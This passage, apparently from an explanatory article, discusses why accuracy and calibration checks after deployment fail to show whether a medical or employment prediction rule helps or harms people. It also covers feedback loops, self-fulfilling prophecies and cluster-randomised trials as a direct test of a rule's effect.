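| Treat patients with good prospects | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good prospects | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The theorem does not cover the employment office, because caseworkers there trained some people in each group, but the office's rule shows the same pattern as the beneficial case in the last row. Unemployment falls and the AUC also falls, from 0.64 to 0.55, so a manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a successful rule.

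van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. In their simulations, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The work doesn't estimate how often this happens in hospitals, but it shows that accuracy after deployment is not a test of the final outcome. They add that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical software seem to focus mostly on predictive performance.

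Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the people with a score of 0.40 have the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deployment did not change either group's outcome rate. The scores match the old rates, so they can match the new rates only if the two are the same. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect.

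Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients whom it doesn't help, survival stays the same and those patients avoid the side effects. With more features, patients who benefit from the rule and patients harmed by it could also share a score, so the model could stay calibrated even though the rule changed many patients' outcomes.

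A harmful rule can also prevent a hospital from collecting the evidence that would show the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of life support, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. The rule eliminates overlap because none of these patients receive the treatment, so the hospital won't find out if the technology later improves enough to save some of them.

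*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts that she will die, and she then dies. The record looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved her.

### What a direct test would require

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and the others do not. The difference in average outcomes between their patients is the effect of deployment. This avoids a weakness of comparing the same hospital before and after, since other policies or general trends may have changed in the meantime.

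Such a trial would test a forecast if the organisation published the forecast first and recorded every decision. The employment agency could introduce the rule in some randomly chosen towns and keep the old practice in others, so that the results would include the effects of any competition for jobs. If the true rates were 0.35 and 0.42, a trial that randomised individuals would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so one office with 1,000 jobseekers would be too small. A trial that randomised towns would need more people, because those in the same town share a job market.

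Suppose caseworkers in the new-rule towns followed the rule exactly, but unemployment was 0.43 there and 0.42 in the other towns. The forecast would have predicted the decisions correctly but not their effects. The agency should first suspect a hidden common cause in its old records, such as keenness.
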